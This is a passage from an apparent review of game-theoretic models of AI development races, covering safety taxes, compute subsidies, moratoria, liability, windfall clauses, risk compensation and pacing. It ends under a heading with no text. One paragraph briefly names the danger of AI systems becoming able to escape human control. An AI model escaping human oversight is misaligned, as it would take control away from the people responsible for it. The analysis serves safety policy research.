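Binding commitments can also help. In the simplified race with two developers, suppose one binds itself to spend 28 percent of its budget on speed instead of 33. The other's best response is to cut its own share to 32 percent, and the probability of disaster falls from 33 to 30 percent. The committed developer's expected payoff rises from 0.333 to 0.337, and its rival's rises to 0.363. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that both developers can gain in their model too. But the rival gains more, so each would rather the other made the commitment. The commitment also has to be binding, because once the rival has slowed down, the first developer would do better by returning to about 33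 percent.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see a role for a public project, if it puts safety ahead of speed and its private competitors become more cautious in response. Adding a competitor on its own makes the race riskier, and they claim only that a cautious public project can improve welfare in some environments.

### Whose carelessness counts

A year earlier, one of the three had found the opposite in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), where two competitors are the worst case and adding more makes them less reckless.

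In Polborn's model, each of N players chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser limits make the technology more powerful, but past some unknown point they cause a disaster that lowers every player's payoff by 1. Only the loosest player's choice affects the risk. If there is no disaster, a player with looseness x wins with a probability proportional to x^α, where α is the decisiveness of the contest, and winning is worth π. Restraint doesn't directly lower a player's payoff or use up any budget.

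A player with stricter limits than the loosest player can relax them and become more powerful without adding any danger. All players therefore end up with limits as loose as those of the player who most wants to win, even if some care much less about winning.

When risk rises in proportion to looseness, Polborn derives the probability of disaster in the safest equilibrium:

P = 1/(1 + N²(1 + π/N)/((N − 1)απ)).

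Suppose that a disaster is ten times as bad as winning is good, so π is 0.1. With two players and α = 3, the formula gives 1/(1 + 4 × 1.05/0.3), which is 1/15, or about 7 percent. With α = 30, where a small advantage nearly decides the contest, it gives 42 percent. (No restraint at all is always an equilibrium too, because a player that tightens its limits alone becomes weaker without making anyone safer.)

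For larger numbers of players, the formula understates the risk of disaster because it only rules out gains from loosening limits very slightly. With five players and α = 30, it gives a risk of 32 percent. But a player that then loosened its limits by 5 percent would gain overall, because its chance of winning if no disaster happens would rise from 20 to 52 percent, while the risk of disaster would rise by only 1.6 percentage points. The probabilities in the table come from Polborn's full equilibrium condition, which requires that players can't gain from larger changes either.

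| Players | Moderately decisive (α = 3) | Highly decisive (α = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6% | 40% |
| 5 | 5% | 38% |
| 10 | 3% | 34% |

The risk still falls as players join, though more slowly than the formula implies.

In the simplified budget race, by contrast, adding developers raises the risk because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. A developer in a field of five wins one time in five, so its own carelessness matters to it only one time in five. In Polborn's model, a player that loosens its limits bears the full risk of being wiped out, whether it wins or loses. As the field grows, a little more power becomes less likely to change the winner, so the player has less reason to take that risk. In the 2013 model, as in the budget race, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and extra developers usually raise the risk.

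Polborn's result also requires that newcomers value winning no more than the existing players do. If the field grows from two to five players at α = 3, and one newcomer values winning three times as much as the others, the risk rises from 7 to 12 percent because everyone matches the most eager player. A larger field is more likely to contain such a player, so the table only weakly supports welcoming more competitors.

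### Compute prices and the safety tax

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) let developers decide how much compute to buy as well as how to divide it. They study the safety tax, AI researcher Paul Christiano's term for the extra cost of deploying an AI system that follows human values instead of an equally capable one that doesn't.

If a developer uses an amount X_p of compute for performance and X_s for safety, it achieves

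performance p = B·X_p^β, and safety s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ).

Here s is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so s = 4 means 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance of safety. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow with compute. When the safety tax θ is above zero, a more capable system is harder to make safe. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. A safe win is worth 1, and every developer loses d if there is a disaster. Any developer can cause a disaster in the main version of the model, while only the winner can in the other version.

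Jensen and colleagues find that for identical developers, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. To see why, suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that a developer gets four times as much compute and divides it in the same proportions. Its performance doubles. The extra safety compute also doubles its safety, but safety falls by a factor of 2^θ because the system is more capable. If θ is 0.5, odds of 4 to 1 against disaster improve to about 5.7 to 1, and the risk falls from 20 to 15 percent. If θ is 1.5, the odds worsen to 2.8 to 1, and the risk rises to 26 percent. A higher price reduces how much compute everyone buys, so in the second case it makes the race safer.

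Extra compute can raise or lower the risk in this model too, but the direction depends on the technology, whereas in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model it depends on the number of firms. A government that wanted to use compute prices for safety would need to know about both. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety grows with compute than on how performance does. They also checked their claims by computer instead of proving them, finding the equilibrium for many combinations of values and accepting a claim if it held for all of them.

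A large enough compute subsidy to one developer can bring the probability of disaster close to zero, because its rivals can hardly compete and the developer can both win and be safe. But unless the safety tax is low, a smaller subsidy raises the probability of disaster. The result assumes that the prize is fixed, and a developer that valued capability for its own sake might use the cheap compute to increase capability, even without a serious rival.

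If a large subsidy isn't possible, the choice of recipient matters. Jensen and colleagues considered two developers, one twice as productive as the other at improving performance, and let one of them buy compute at half price. With a fairly high safety tax, helping the stronger developer is better, because a larger lead relieves the pressure on it. With a low tax and independent risks, helping the weaker one is better, because it would otherwise skimp on safety to keep up. With a very high tax, subsidizing neither is best.

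Subsidizing the more cautious developer reliably helps only in special cases. If caution means believing that safety is hard to achieve, the subsidy should go to the cautious developer when only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy. If their beliefs differ only somewhat, subsidizing the cautious developer often does harm. If caution means expecting a disaster to be worse, subsidizing the less cautious developer is often better, because the cautious one gives up less safety when its rival becomes stronger.

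### How safety gains turn into speed

Better safety techniques reduce the danger at any given speed. They also reduce how much danger extra speed adds, so developers have reason to go faster.

The equations of Jensen and colleagues can be solved for a simple case with two identical developers, independent risks, α = β = θ = 0.5, and B, d and the price of compute all equal to 1. If A is 10, the probability of disaster is 27 percent. Suppose a breakthrough doubles A, so that the same effort doubles the odds that an AI is safe. If neither developer changed its spending, the risk would fall to 15 percent. But each developer cuts its safety compute by about a quarter and uses 40 percent more compute for performance, so the risk falls only to 18 percent. These changes in spending cancel a little over a quarter of the improvement.

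In Polborn's model, players cancel the whole benefit of safer technology by loosening their limits, until they have no limits left to loosen. His formula for the equilibrium probability of disaster doesn't include how dangerous the technology is at a given level of looseness. If researchers make it half as dangerous, players loosen their limits twice as far and the risk stays the same. For example, with two players and α = 30, if the risk without any restraint is 80 percent, the equilibrium risk is 42 percent. Halving the danger lowers the unrestrained risk to 40 percent, but the players now drop all restraint, so the actual risk falls by less than two points. Halving the danger again lowers the risk to 20 percent. If the players had already abandoned all restraint, they would get the full benefit from the first improvement.

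In the 2013 model, making careless AI less dangerous can raise the risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh, who model a race that unfolds over time, also find that there can be an equilibrium in which firms race even if safety progresses almost as fast as they can develop AI.

The models differ greatly in how much of the improvement remains. The most remains when developers face another limit on their speed, or when a rule prevents them from trading safety for speed. Safety research can still be useful, but estimates of its benefit that hold developers' behavior constant will usually be too high.

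### Safety work that costs no speed

One objection to all these models is that safety often makes a product better. Few people would buy a self-driving car that performs well but crashes. Jensen and colleagues use this example to illustrate a low or even negative safety tax, where the market rewards only safe systems. They also cite evidence that language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improve in similar ways as they get larger. Where safety improves the product, competition pushes developers toward it rather than into a race to the bottom.

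Customers reward the safety they can observe. If an AI system invents facts or ruins a file, they can switch to a competitor. But they can't compare how two systems would behave if they became able to escape human control, because that failure might not show until it was too late to switch. A developer can therefore have strong commercial reasons to make its product reliable and still underinvest in preventing a disaster.

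Limits on use are harder to reconcile with competition. Jensen and colleagues point out that a carmaker can allow self-driving only on highways or also on city streets. Including city streets makes the car more useful but makes safety more expensive to achieve. Polborn's measure of looseness, which is how much an AI may do independently, involves the same tradeoff. Holding back a finished system for further tests takes time even if the tests themselves cost little.

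Safety research that needs a lot of compute may not slow capability research if the compute comes from elsewhere. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that takes it from the compute used to serve customers. His example lab uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. If the extra safety compute comes out of the customers' share, every new capability still arrives on the same date. In his calibration, most of the safety compute comes early, and customers lose services worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the takeoff period. The probability of disaster falls from 75 percent, which he again takes as given, to 51 percent.

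In Gan's model, the lab has a regulator but no active rival, and its compute grows at the same rate however badly it treats its customers. In a race, customers help pay for the next year's compute. A developer that served them less would keep its speed today but might lose some later, so moving compute from customers to safety may only postpone the trade-off between safety and speed.

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. For example, a method for getting a model to follow instructions more closely may make it both easier to control and more useful for research. Developers will do such work without outside pressure because it speeds them up. But it also makes dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, which leaves less time for the rest of safety research to catch up.

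## Who is harmed by a disaster, and what losing the race costs

In the 2013 model, a disaster wipes out the payoff of every developer, including the careful ones. In other models, carelessness leads to a private setback that ruins only the developer that took the risk. For instance, a company whose AI fails in public might lose its customers while its rivals carry on. A small change to the two-developer game of Roussel and colleagues shows how much this difference matters.

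In that game, a racer's win ends in disaster 15 percent of the time. Suppose instead that a disaster harms only the winner, and the loser gets 0 whether or not there is a disaster. The payoff from racing against a pausing rival stays the same, because a pausing rival never causes a disaster, so mutual pausing becomes an equilibrium at the same disaster severity as before. But mutual racing stops being an equilibrium once a disaster is about 3.2 times as bad as a safe win is good, instead of 8.9 times.

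Pausing gives a developer little protection against a shared disaster. If both developers are racing and one switches to pausing, it cuts its risk of a private setback from 7.5 percent to zero. If the disaster is shared, the same switch cuts the risk only from 15 to 12 percent, because the rival is still racing and now wins more often.

### How unsafe behavior spreads by imitation

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which each player bears only its own setbacks. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy those who are doing better instead of working out an equilibrium.

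Developers compete in pairs over many rounds. In each round they split a small market benefit in proportion to their speeds, and the first to complete all the rounds wins a large prize. A safe developer pays a small cost in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed, k, but with probability r it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. A developer that is unsafe in only half the rounds runs half this risk.

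A population of 100 virtual developers follows three strategies. Some are always safe and some always unsafe. The others are conditionally safe, which means that they start out safe and then copy their opponent's previous move. From time to time, a developer with payoff f looks at another with payoff f′ and adopts its strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β(f′ − f))),

where β is the strength of imitation. At β = 0.1, a developer copies a strategy that earns 10 more 73 percent of the time, and one that earns 10 less 27 percent of the time. Now and then a developer also tries a strategy at random.

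In a short race, the prize is much larger than the market benefits. The table shows a developer's payoff for k = 1.5 and r = 0.6, scaled so that winning the whole prize at safe speed is worth 1.

| | Opponent safe | Opponent unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer safe** | 0.50 | 0 |
| **Developer unsafe** | 0.60 | 0.30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but the dilemma exists only for some values of r. Two safe developers each get 1/2, and two unsafe ones get (1 − r)k/2, so universal safety pays developers more when

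r > 1 − 1/k.

For safety to spread by imitation, it has to earn more on average against an even mix of opponents. That requires 1/2 to exceed (1 − r)(k + k/2), or

r > 1 − 1/(3k).

At k = 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, developers become unsafe and earn more that way, so a rule that forced them to be safe would lower their payoffs. Above 78 percent, they learn to be safe without any rule. Between the two thresholds, they would all earn more by being safe, but imitation makes them unsafe. Han and colleagues recommend regulation in this range. With five developers in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94 percent, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer that beats the rest.

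These recommendations are based only on developers' payoffs. If a setback also hurt customers or bystanders, safety would become worthwhile for society at a lower r, and a rule could be justified even if it made every developer poorer.

The thresholds also depend on an odd assumption that when an unsafe winner suffers a setback, the prize disappears, even though its safe rival is unharmed and could go on to finish. If setbacks struck developers independently and the survivor took the prize, the range in which regulation is needed at k = 1.5 would shrink from 33–78 percent to roughly 58–59 percent. A safe developer would then gain from its unsafe rival's setback, and the risk of private harm would deter unsafe development in most of the cases that otherwise need regulation.

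### Long races and detection

If a race takes a million rounds, the prize hardly matters, and developers' earnings come almost entirely from the market benefit. In the main example, this benefit is 4 per round and safety costs 1. Two safe developers split the benefit and earn 1 each per round, while two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − r) each. Both therefore do better being unsafe when r is below 50 percent, but conditionally safe developers prevail over unsafe ones once r exceeds 25 percent. Han and colleagues conclude from this that a regulator in a long race may need to encourage risk-taking.

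That conclusion partly depends on an inconsistency in the model's payoffs. A conditionally safe developer facing an unsafe opponent is itself unsafe in every round but the first, but the payoff formula leaves out its risk of a setback. If it ran the same risk as its opponent, the 25 percent threshold would rise to 50 percent, the same level at which both developers start to benefit from safety.

A weaker version of the argument still holds when developers risk being caught. If customers discover that a product is unsafe, its developer loses that round's benefit. With a 30 percent chance of discovery in each round, always-safe developers prevail over unsafe ones once r exceeds 34 percent, although universal safety pays developers more only when r exceeds 45 percent. In a short race, discovery barely affects behavior, because it costs a developer one round's revenue and does not reduce the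 prize. A fine proportional to current sales would have the same weakness.

In a supplement, Han and colleagues let the setback destroy the safe opponent's earnings too. This changes little in short races, since a safe developer that loses to an unsafe one has almost no earnings to lose. In long races it makes unsafe behavior more common. Without detection, always-safe developers prevail over unsafe ones when r exceeds 64 percent if the harm is private, but r must exceed 74 percent if the harm is shared. Imitators compare payoffs, and a shared disaster lowers the safe developer's payoff as well as the unsafe one's.

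### Well-connected developers

Han and colleagues assume that every developer is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates the same race on networks of up to about a thousand developers. Each developer plays against its neighbors, adds up its payoffs and sometimes copies a neighbor that does better.

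On a square grid, where everyone has four neighbors, the results were almost the same as in the original model. They differed more on scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many connections and most developers have few. In short races on these networks, unsafe behavior was less common for nearly all combinations of speed and risk, and the range where regulation was needed shrank but did not disappear. The effect was stronger when a developer's neighbors tended to be connected to one another.

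A likely explanation is that hubs earn more because they take part in more races, so their neighbors copy them. A safe hub then ends up racing safe opponents, which raises its payoff further, while an unsafe hub makes its neighbors unsafe, which lowers its payoff. The effect nearly disappeared when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of neighbors, which fits this explanation.

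They also made some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected (the hubs). In short races, this sharply reduced unsafe behavior in the rest of the network. In long races, making only the largest hub permanently safe was usually enough to make everyone safe, even when developers would have earned more by taking risks. Without permanently safe developers, scale-free networks sometimes increased unsafe behavior in long races, even when safety was better for the group.

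This result is unlikely to carry over to the leading AI companies. There are only a handful of them, and each competes with all the others, so their network is closer to the original model than to a thousand developers linked by hubs. The result may apply better to the many smaller firms that build products on a few companies' models and adopt those companies' practices.

### When mutual pausing is stable

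In a race with a shared disaster, much depends on how bad it is to lose safely. Roussel and colleagues measure this by the winner's advantage, W. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so W is 0 if losing safely is as good as winning, and 1 if the winner takes everything. A disaster costs both states C. When C is 0, the payoffs are the same as in the 2013 model, and W is simply enmity under another name. (In one line of their derivation, the letter e stands where W belongs.)

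A state's expected payoff can be written as

1 − W × (chance of a safe loss) − (1 + C) × (chance of disaster).

Suppose the two states are equally capable, a racer's AI is safe 85 percent of the time, and a racer beats a pauser 80 percent of the time. Take C = 0 first. If both pause, each loses safely half the time and has an expected payoff of 1 − 0.5W. A state that races alone loses safely only 20 percent of the time but creates a 12 percent risk of disaster, so its expected payoff is 0.88 − 0.2W. Mutual pausing is stable if racing alone is no better, which requires W ≤ 0.4.

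If the rival is racing, a state that pauses has a 68 percent chance of a safe loss and a 12 percent chance of disaster. If it races too, the chances are 42.5 percent and 15 percent. Racing therefore lowers the chance of a safe loss by 25.5 percentage points and raises the chance of disaster by 3, which makes it the better choice once W exceeds about 0.12.

Mutual pausing is therefore the only stable outcome when W is below 0.12. Between 0.12 and 0.4, the states play a coordination game, in which both outcomes are stable. Above 0.4, they race. Both thresholds grow in proportion to 1 + C:

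| Cost of disaster (C) | Only pausing is stable | Both are stable | Only racing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | W below 0.12 | W from 0.12 to 0.40 | W above 0.40 |
| 1 | W below 0.24 | W from 0.24 to 0.80 | W above 0.80 |
| 3 | W below 0.47 | W above 0.47 | never |
| 8 | always | never | never |

Luck also helps, because it makes speed less of an advantage. If a racer beats a pauser only 68 percent of the time, the thresholds at C = 0 rise from 0.12 and 0.40 to 0.32 and 0.57.

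A gap in capability allows another outcome, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose W is 1, C is 2, and the leader wins 90 percent of the time when both states make the same choice. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10 percent to about 31 percent, enough to outweigh the danger to itself. The leader does better by pausing whatever the laggard does, since it is likely to win anyway. The probability of disaster is then about 5 percent, all of it due to the laggard's racing.

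Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more feasible because governments take the harm from losing control more seriously. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments founded from 2023 onward. This is evidence of wider concern, but C measures the harm from a disaster relative to the value of a safe win. If governments now also expect more from winning, C may not have risen.

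The game's "moratorium" is weaker than the word suggests, because two pausing states still get superintelligence, without risk, and one of them wins. If a moratorium instead meant that neither state built it, a state that broke the agreement would have no competitor. At C = 0, its expected payoff would be 0.85, so the agreement would be stable only if going without superintelligence were worth at least 85 percent of a safe win. If going without it were worth 0, C would have to be at least 5.7 for the agreement to be stable.

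### The suicide region

In the moratorium game, a bad enough disaster makes pausing stable, but Tan (2026) claims that no disaster is bad enough to stop a race already under way. His paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (the current version of *The Suicide Region*), models the race as a preemption game, in which players act early for fear that a rival will act first.

Two players can each deploy an AGI worth V at a cost of I. It is safe with probability q. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. In the simplest case the first to deploy takes the whole prize, so the expected payoffs are

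first mover: qV − (1 − q)D − I

second mover: −(1 − q)D.

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares them. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Moving first is better whenever V exceeds I/q, however large D is, but it has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds (I + (1 − q)D)/q. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where players deploy even though their expected payoff is negative.

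Suppose that V is 30, I is 10, D is 200 and q is 0.8. The first mover's expected payoff is 24 − 40 − 10, or −26, and the second mover's is −40. Deploying first therefore has a negative expected payoff, but it is still 14 better than moving second. If D doubles, the payoffs fall to −66 and −80, and the difference is still 14. The suicide region covers values of V from 12.5 to 62.5 with the original D, and from 12.5 to 112.5 when D doubles.

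Tan describes this as catastrophic risk enlarging the region instead of deterring the race. In his model, though, players deploy when V is above 12.5 in either case, so a larger D causes no additional deployments. It changes only how many deployments have a negative expected payoff.

### Does the disaster really cancel out?

As in the race for a prize with negative value, the disaster cancels out only if the rival is certain to deploy and its AI is exactly as safe as the player's own. Tan drops the assumption of equal safety when he considers players that think they are safer than their rivals. If the rival's AI has only a 0.7 probability of being safe, the second mover's payoff falls to −60, and the advantage of deploying first rises from 14 to 34. He calls the extra 20 a saviour premium. It grows with D, so players that fear a disaster more have more reason to hurry.

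The same arithmetic can favor waiting. In Tan's model, safety improves with research time, but he compares the two payoffs as if the rival would deploy at the same moment. If holding back meant that the rival deployed a year later, with a 0.9 probability of safety, the second mover's expected payoff would be −20, which is better than the −26 from going first. The advantage of waiting grows with D.

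Tan gives no payoff for the case in which nobody deploys. Suppose that case is worth 0 to each player, and the rival deploys with probability x if the player holds back. Holding back is then worth −40x, and deploying is better only if x is above 65 percent. If D were 2,000 instead of 200, x would have to be above 96.5 percent. A worse disaster therefore deters a player that has any real doubt about whether its rival will deploy. If both players hold back, neither gains by deploying alone, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium, as it is in the moratorium game when C is large.

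Tan replies that games like Abraham and colleagues' describe the choice before a race begins, whereas he describes a race in which the rival accelerates by default. His account fits a company reasonably well if it believes several others are about to deploy no matter what it does. It fits two governments less well if each can watch the other and respond. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could restore caution while a rival is far from being able to deploy, but he expects a sprint once both are close.

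He predicts that a limited AI disaster, often called a warning shot, would not slow the race, because it would only raise the players' estimate of D. It might speed up the race if each player thinks it is the safest. But a warning shot could also lead each player to expect restraint from the other, or make both realize they had overestimated their own safety. At V = 30 in the example, lowering q from 0.8 to 0.3 for both players eliminates the advantage of going first.

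### Making the winner pay

If shared harm weakens the incentive to take care, one remedy is to add private harm. Tan proposes a liability that falls only on the player that deploys an unsafe AI. Because the second mover does not owe it, the liability does not cancel out when a player compares moving first with moving second. He calculates that a liability of 2D would make a player wait until deployment was worthwhile for both players together. In the example, the liability would be 400 and the player would deploy at a V of 112.5. A liability of D would be enough to eliminate the suicide region as he defines it, because the first mover would then deploy only when its expected payoff, before liability, was at least zero.

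No company or state could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and nobody could collect it after an extinction. Tan therefore suggests that developers deposit collateral in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. In his formula, the developer pays only when its AI turns out to be unsafe, so the formula doesn't describe this scheme. The forfeit works more like a fixed fee, and its effect on safety depends on how well the certifiers can recognize a dangerous system.

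Even a large deposit may be too small if winning brings decisive power over everyone else. Tan recommends combining liability with a larger share for the loser. If the second mover gets half the prize, going first brings no advantage. In the example, a share of 44 percent would be enough to delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both players together.

### Sharing the winner's gains

A windfall clause is a commitment by AI firms to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such a commitment to the 2013 model. The winner gives away a share τ of the prize, and every firm, including the losers, puts some value on the donations. The number g measures how much less a firm values donated money than money it wins itself. At g = 0 the firm values the two equally, and at g = 1 the donation is as worthless to the firm as a disaster.

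Both the winner and the losers get something from the donated part, so the firms compete only over what remains. They behave as if their enmity had fallen from e to

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τg).

In a public-information race with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety without a clause is 0.4. If the firms pledge 60 percent of the prize and g is 0.2, the effective enmity falls to 0.23 and the leader's safety rises to 0.88. The leader keeps less of the prize but is much more likely to avoid a disaster, so its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.77. A pledge of about 65 percent would make it choose complete safety.

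Firms can therefore gain by signing, and they gain most when the race is dangerous. When μ = 2 and e = 0.5, two firms that don't yet know their capabilities would agree to give away the entire prize if g were no higher than about 0.4. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm has to make the commitment alone.

The benefit nearly disappears when firms care little about the causes that receive the money. If g is 0.9 in the example, a 60 percent pledge raises the leader's safety only from 0.40 to 0.46, and its expected payoff falls to 0.21, so it would refuse to sign. A leader far enough ahead to choose complete safety without a pledge would also lose by signing, and the pledge would not make anyone safer.

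In the 2013 model, hidden capabilities also leave some risk however small enmity becomes. For two firms at μ = 1, even a pledge of nearly the whole prize would leave the probability of disaster at about 33 percent.

Small transfers may also achieve less than the 2013 model implies, because that model assumes developers adjust their safety gradually. In the moratorium game with C = 0, cutting W from 0.9 to 0.5 leaves racing as the only stable outcome. Cutting it to 0.3 makes pausing possible, but W has to fall below 0.12 to rule out racing. The loser would then receive at least 88 percent of the value of a safe win.

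This assumes that the winner's gains can be divided. Profits can be, but a state that wants military supremacy can't give part of it away. The winner must also keep its promise to share after the race, when its AI may have made it powerful enough to ignore the courts.

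## Racing and slowing down over time

Most of the models so far give each developer a single choice. Han and colleagues let players respond to an opponent's last move, but in their model the technology does not become safer over time. Real developers watch one another for years and can pause and resume, so a developer can slow down on condition that its rivals do too. Pausing may also give it time to learn how to build the same system more safely.

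### Waiting to learn

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states competing over a risky technology such as an AI weapon. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has a fixed chance of rising by one level. Both states see these levels and decide whether to deploy. A state at level 2 can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better. The more capable version is more likely to win the race, but also to cause a disaster that harms both states. The reason to wait is that a state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without danger.

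The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, but each state gets −1 if there is a disaster. As in the 2013 model, e is enmity and is less than 1.

For example, suppose two states are tied at level 2. If both wait for mastery, each expects to lose half the time, an expected loss of e/2. If one deploys the weaker version instead, the race ends with probability q, in either a win or a disaster, and the probability of a disaster is δ. Deploying therefore avoids the expected loss of e/2 with probability q but adds an expected loss of δ, so the state deploys when eq is greater than 2δ. If e is 0.3, q is 0.5 and δ is 0.05, then eq is 0.15 and 2δ is 0.10, so neither state waits.

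### Safety improvements that raise the risk

Stafford and colleagues found that making the most capable version safer can make a disaster more likely, because states that had held back then use it, an effect known as risk compensation. In their example, enmity is 0.3, one state is at level 2 and the other is at level 1. The weaker version keeps a 5 percent risk of disaster per attempt, while the risk of the most capable version varies. They report that behavior changes when that risk is about 17 percent and again at about 20 percent. The overall probabilities in the table follow from the model's rules.

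| Risk of the most capable version | What the states do | Overall probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait while one is ahead; if tied, they deploy the weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits; if tied, both deploy the most capable one | 9% |
| 16% | Both always deploy the most capable version they can build | 17% |
| 6% | The same | 6% |

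A breakthrough that cut the risk of the capable version from 22 to 16 percent would more than quadruple the overall probability of disaster. Even a cut to 6 percent would leave the race slightly more dangerous than before. Where there are several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues use the least dangerous one, so these are the best cases.

The jumps are large partly because a state has few versions to choose from. In Jensen and colleagues' model, where developers adjust their spending gradually, the extra speed cancels only part of a safety gain. Risk compensation also matters less between bitter rivals. At an enmity of 0.6, states keep using the capable version at higher levels of risk, so making it safer is more likely to help.

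Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back safety results until these are large enough to outweigh the extra deployment they would encourage. They also suggest making the weaker version safer, so that states choose it over the capable one. The second proposal is easier to defend, because withholding safety research does harm if the states were going to deploy anyway, and a researcher would have to know the states' enmity and intentions to tell whether they were.

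### The laggard that can still win

A laggard at level 1 has no weaker version to fall back on, so it can only take the full risk or wait. If it catches up, it can get the same capability from a version it understands better. Stafford and colleagues therefore found that a tie is safer than a gap when enmity is high and the laggard's technology has a decent chance of winning. When enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits, and the risk rises if it catches up.

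In the 2013 model with public information, by contrast, a tie is the most dangerous position. Developers in that model cannot wait, so an equally capable rival only gives them a reason to cut safety. In the model discussed here, two tied states each have an even chance of mastering the technology first, so both have something to lose by deploying early.

States in this model learn at the same rate whatever they do, and they cannot base their restraint on each other's past behavior. A companion paper, *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), examines pacts in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

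### A race with adjustable speed

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, responds to AI company leaders' calls for pacing. In its model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability, A, is the sum of its past speeds. The safety threshold rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. Pacing means keeping the more advanced firm exactly on this threshold, so it develops at speed g.

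The hazard depends on D, which measures how far the more advanced firm is above the threshold. It is zero when D is zero or less. It may jump to a positive level as soon as D exceeds zero, and as D grows further it stays constant or rises, but never at an increasing rate. A pause does not end the danger immediately, because the firms' existing AI remains dangerous until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

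Until then, firm i with rival j earns profit at the rate

exp(αA_i − βA_j), where α is greater than β and both are positive.

With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm's own racing adds 2 to the growth rate of its profit, and its rival's racing subtracts 1. Profits grow at a rate of 1 per unit of time if both firms race, and 0.5 if both pace at g = 0.5. Firms discount future profit at a rate r, which must exceed α − β for total discounted profit to be finite.

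The hazard can rise throughout a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing forever, from a tie on the threshold, worth exactly as much as it is under the actual, changing hazard. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, the effective hazard is simply that number. Per unit of initial profit, each firm's payoffs from a tie on the threshold are

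racing together: 1/(r − (α − β) + effective hazard)

pacing together: 1/(r − g(α − β)).

### When pacing can last

The main theorem compares the effective hazard with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. It applies to equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on current capabilities and the safety threshold, and no firm could gain by deviating, whatever the starting position. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

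- Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has two firms that start level on the threshold pacing forever.
- From 0.5 to 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium, and the strategy of always racing is not.

At r = 3 the payoffs are as follows.

| Effective hazard | Racing together | Pacing together | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | Racing |
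| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.1 | 0.323 | 0.400 | Pacing |

The cutoffs measure what a firm gives up by slowing down. Dropping from full speed to g lowers its profit growth by (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example. If its rival slows down too, the firm gets (1 − g)β back, so the net reduction is only 0.5. Slowing down together is therefore worthwhile at a lower hazard than slowing down alone.

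Below the lower cutoff, no promise or threat can make pacing last. A firm that starts level with its rival and always races is never behind, so its own speed determines the danger, and a slower rival only increases the firm's profit. Whatever the rival does, the firm gets at least the payoff it would get if both raced, and below the cutoff this is more than it would get from pacing.

Between the cutoffs, both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring that about alone. The example in the paper has an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader stands on the threshold, 0.1 ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader paces, the rival closes the gap at a speed of 0.5 and catches up after 0.2 units of time. During this time the leader is safe and its profit stays flat. Then the race resumes, without the lead. The leader's payoff is

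(1 − e^(−0.6))/3 + e^(−0.6) × 0.3448 = 0.3396,

compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. A short spell of safety does not make up for the lost lead. If the rival were going to pace after catching up, the last factor would be 0.4 instead of 0.3448, and the same slowdown would be worth 0.370.

The danger in this middle range depends on what each firm expects of the other, as in the coordination games of earlier sections. Two firms that begin on the threshold face no risk if they pace, but if they race under a constant hazard of 0.9, the probability of disaster is 59 percent after one unit of time and 93 percent after three.

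Above the upper cutoff, the leader in the example would slow down even if its rival kept racing, so always racing is not an equilibrium strategy. This does not guarantee safety. Two tied firms that each believed the other would always race would still have no reason to slow down, because the rival's racing would keep the danger going anyway. The theorem shows only that this belief is wrong if a firm with a lead acts in its own interest.

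### What pacing requires of the leader

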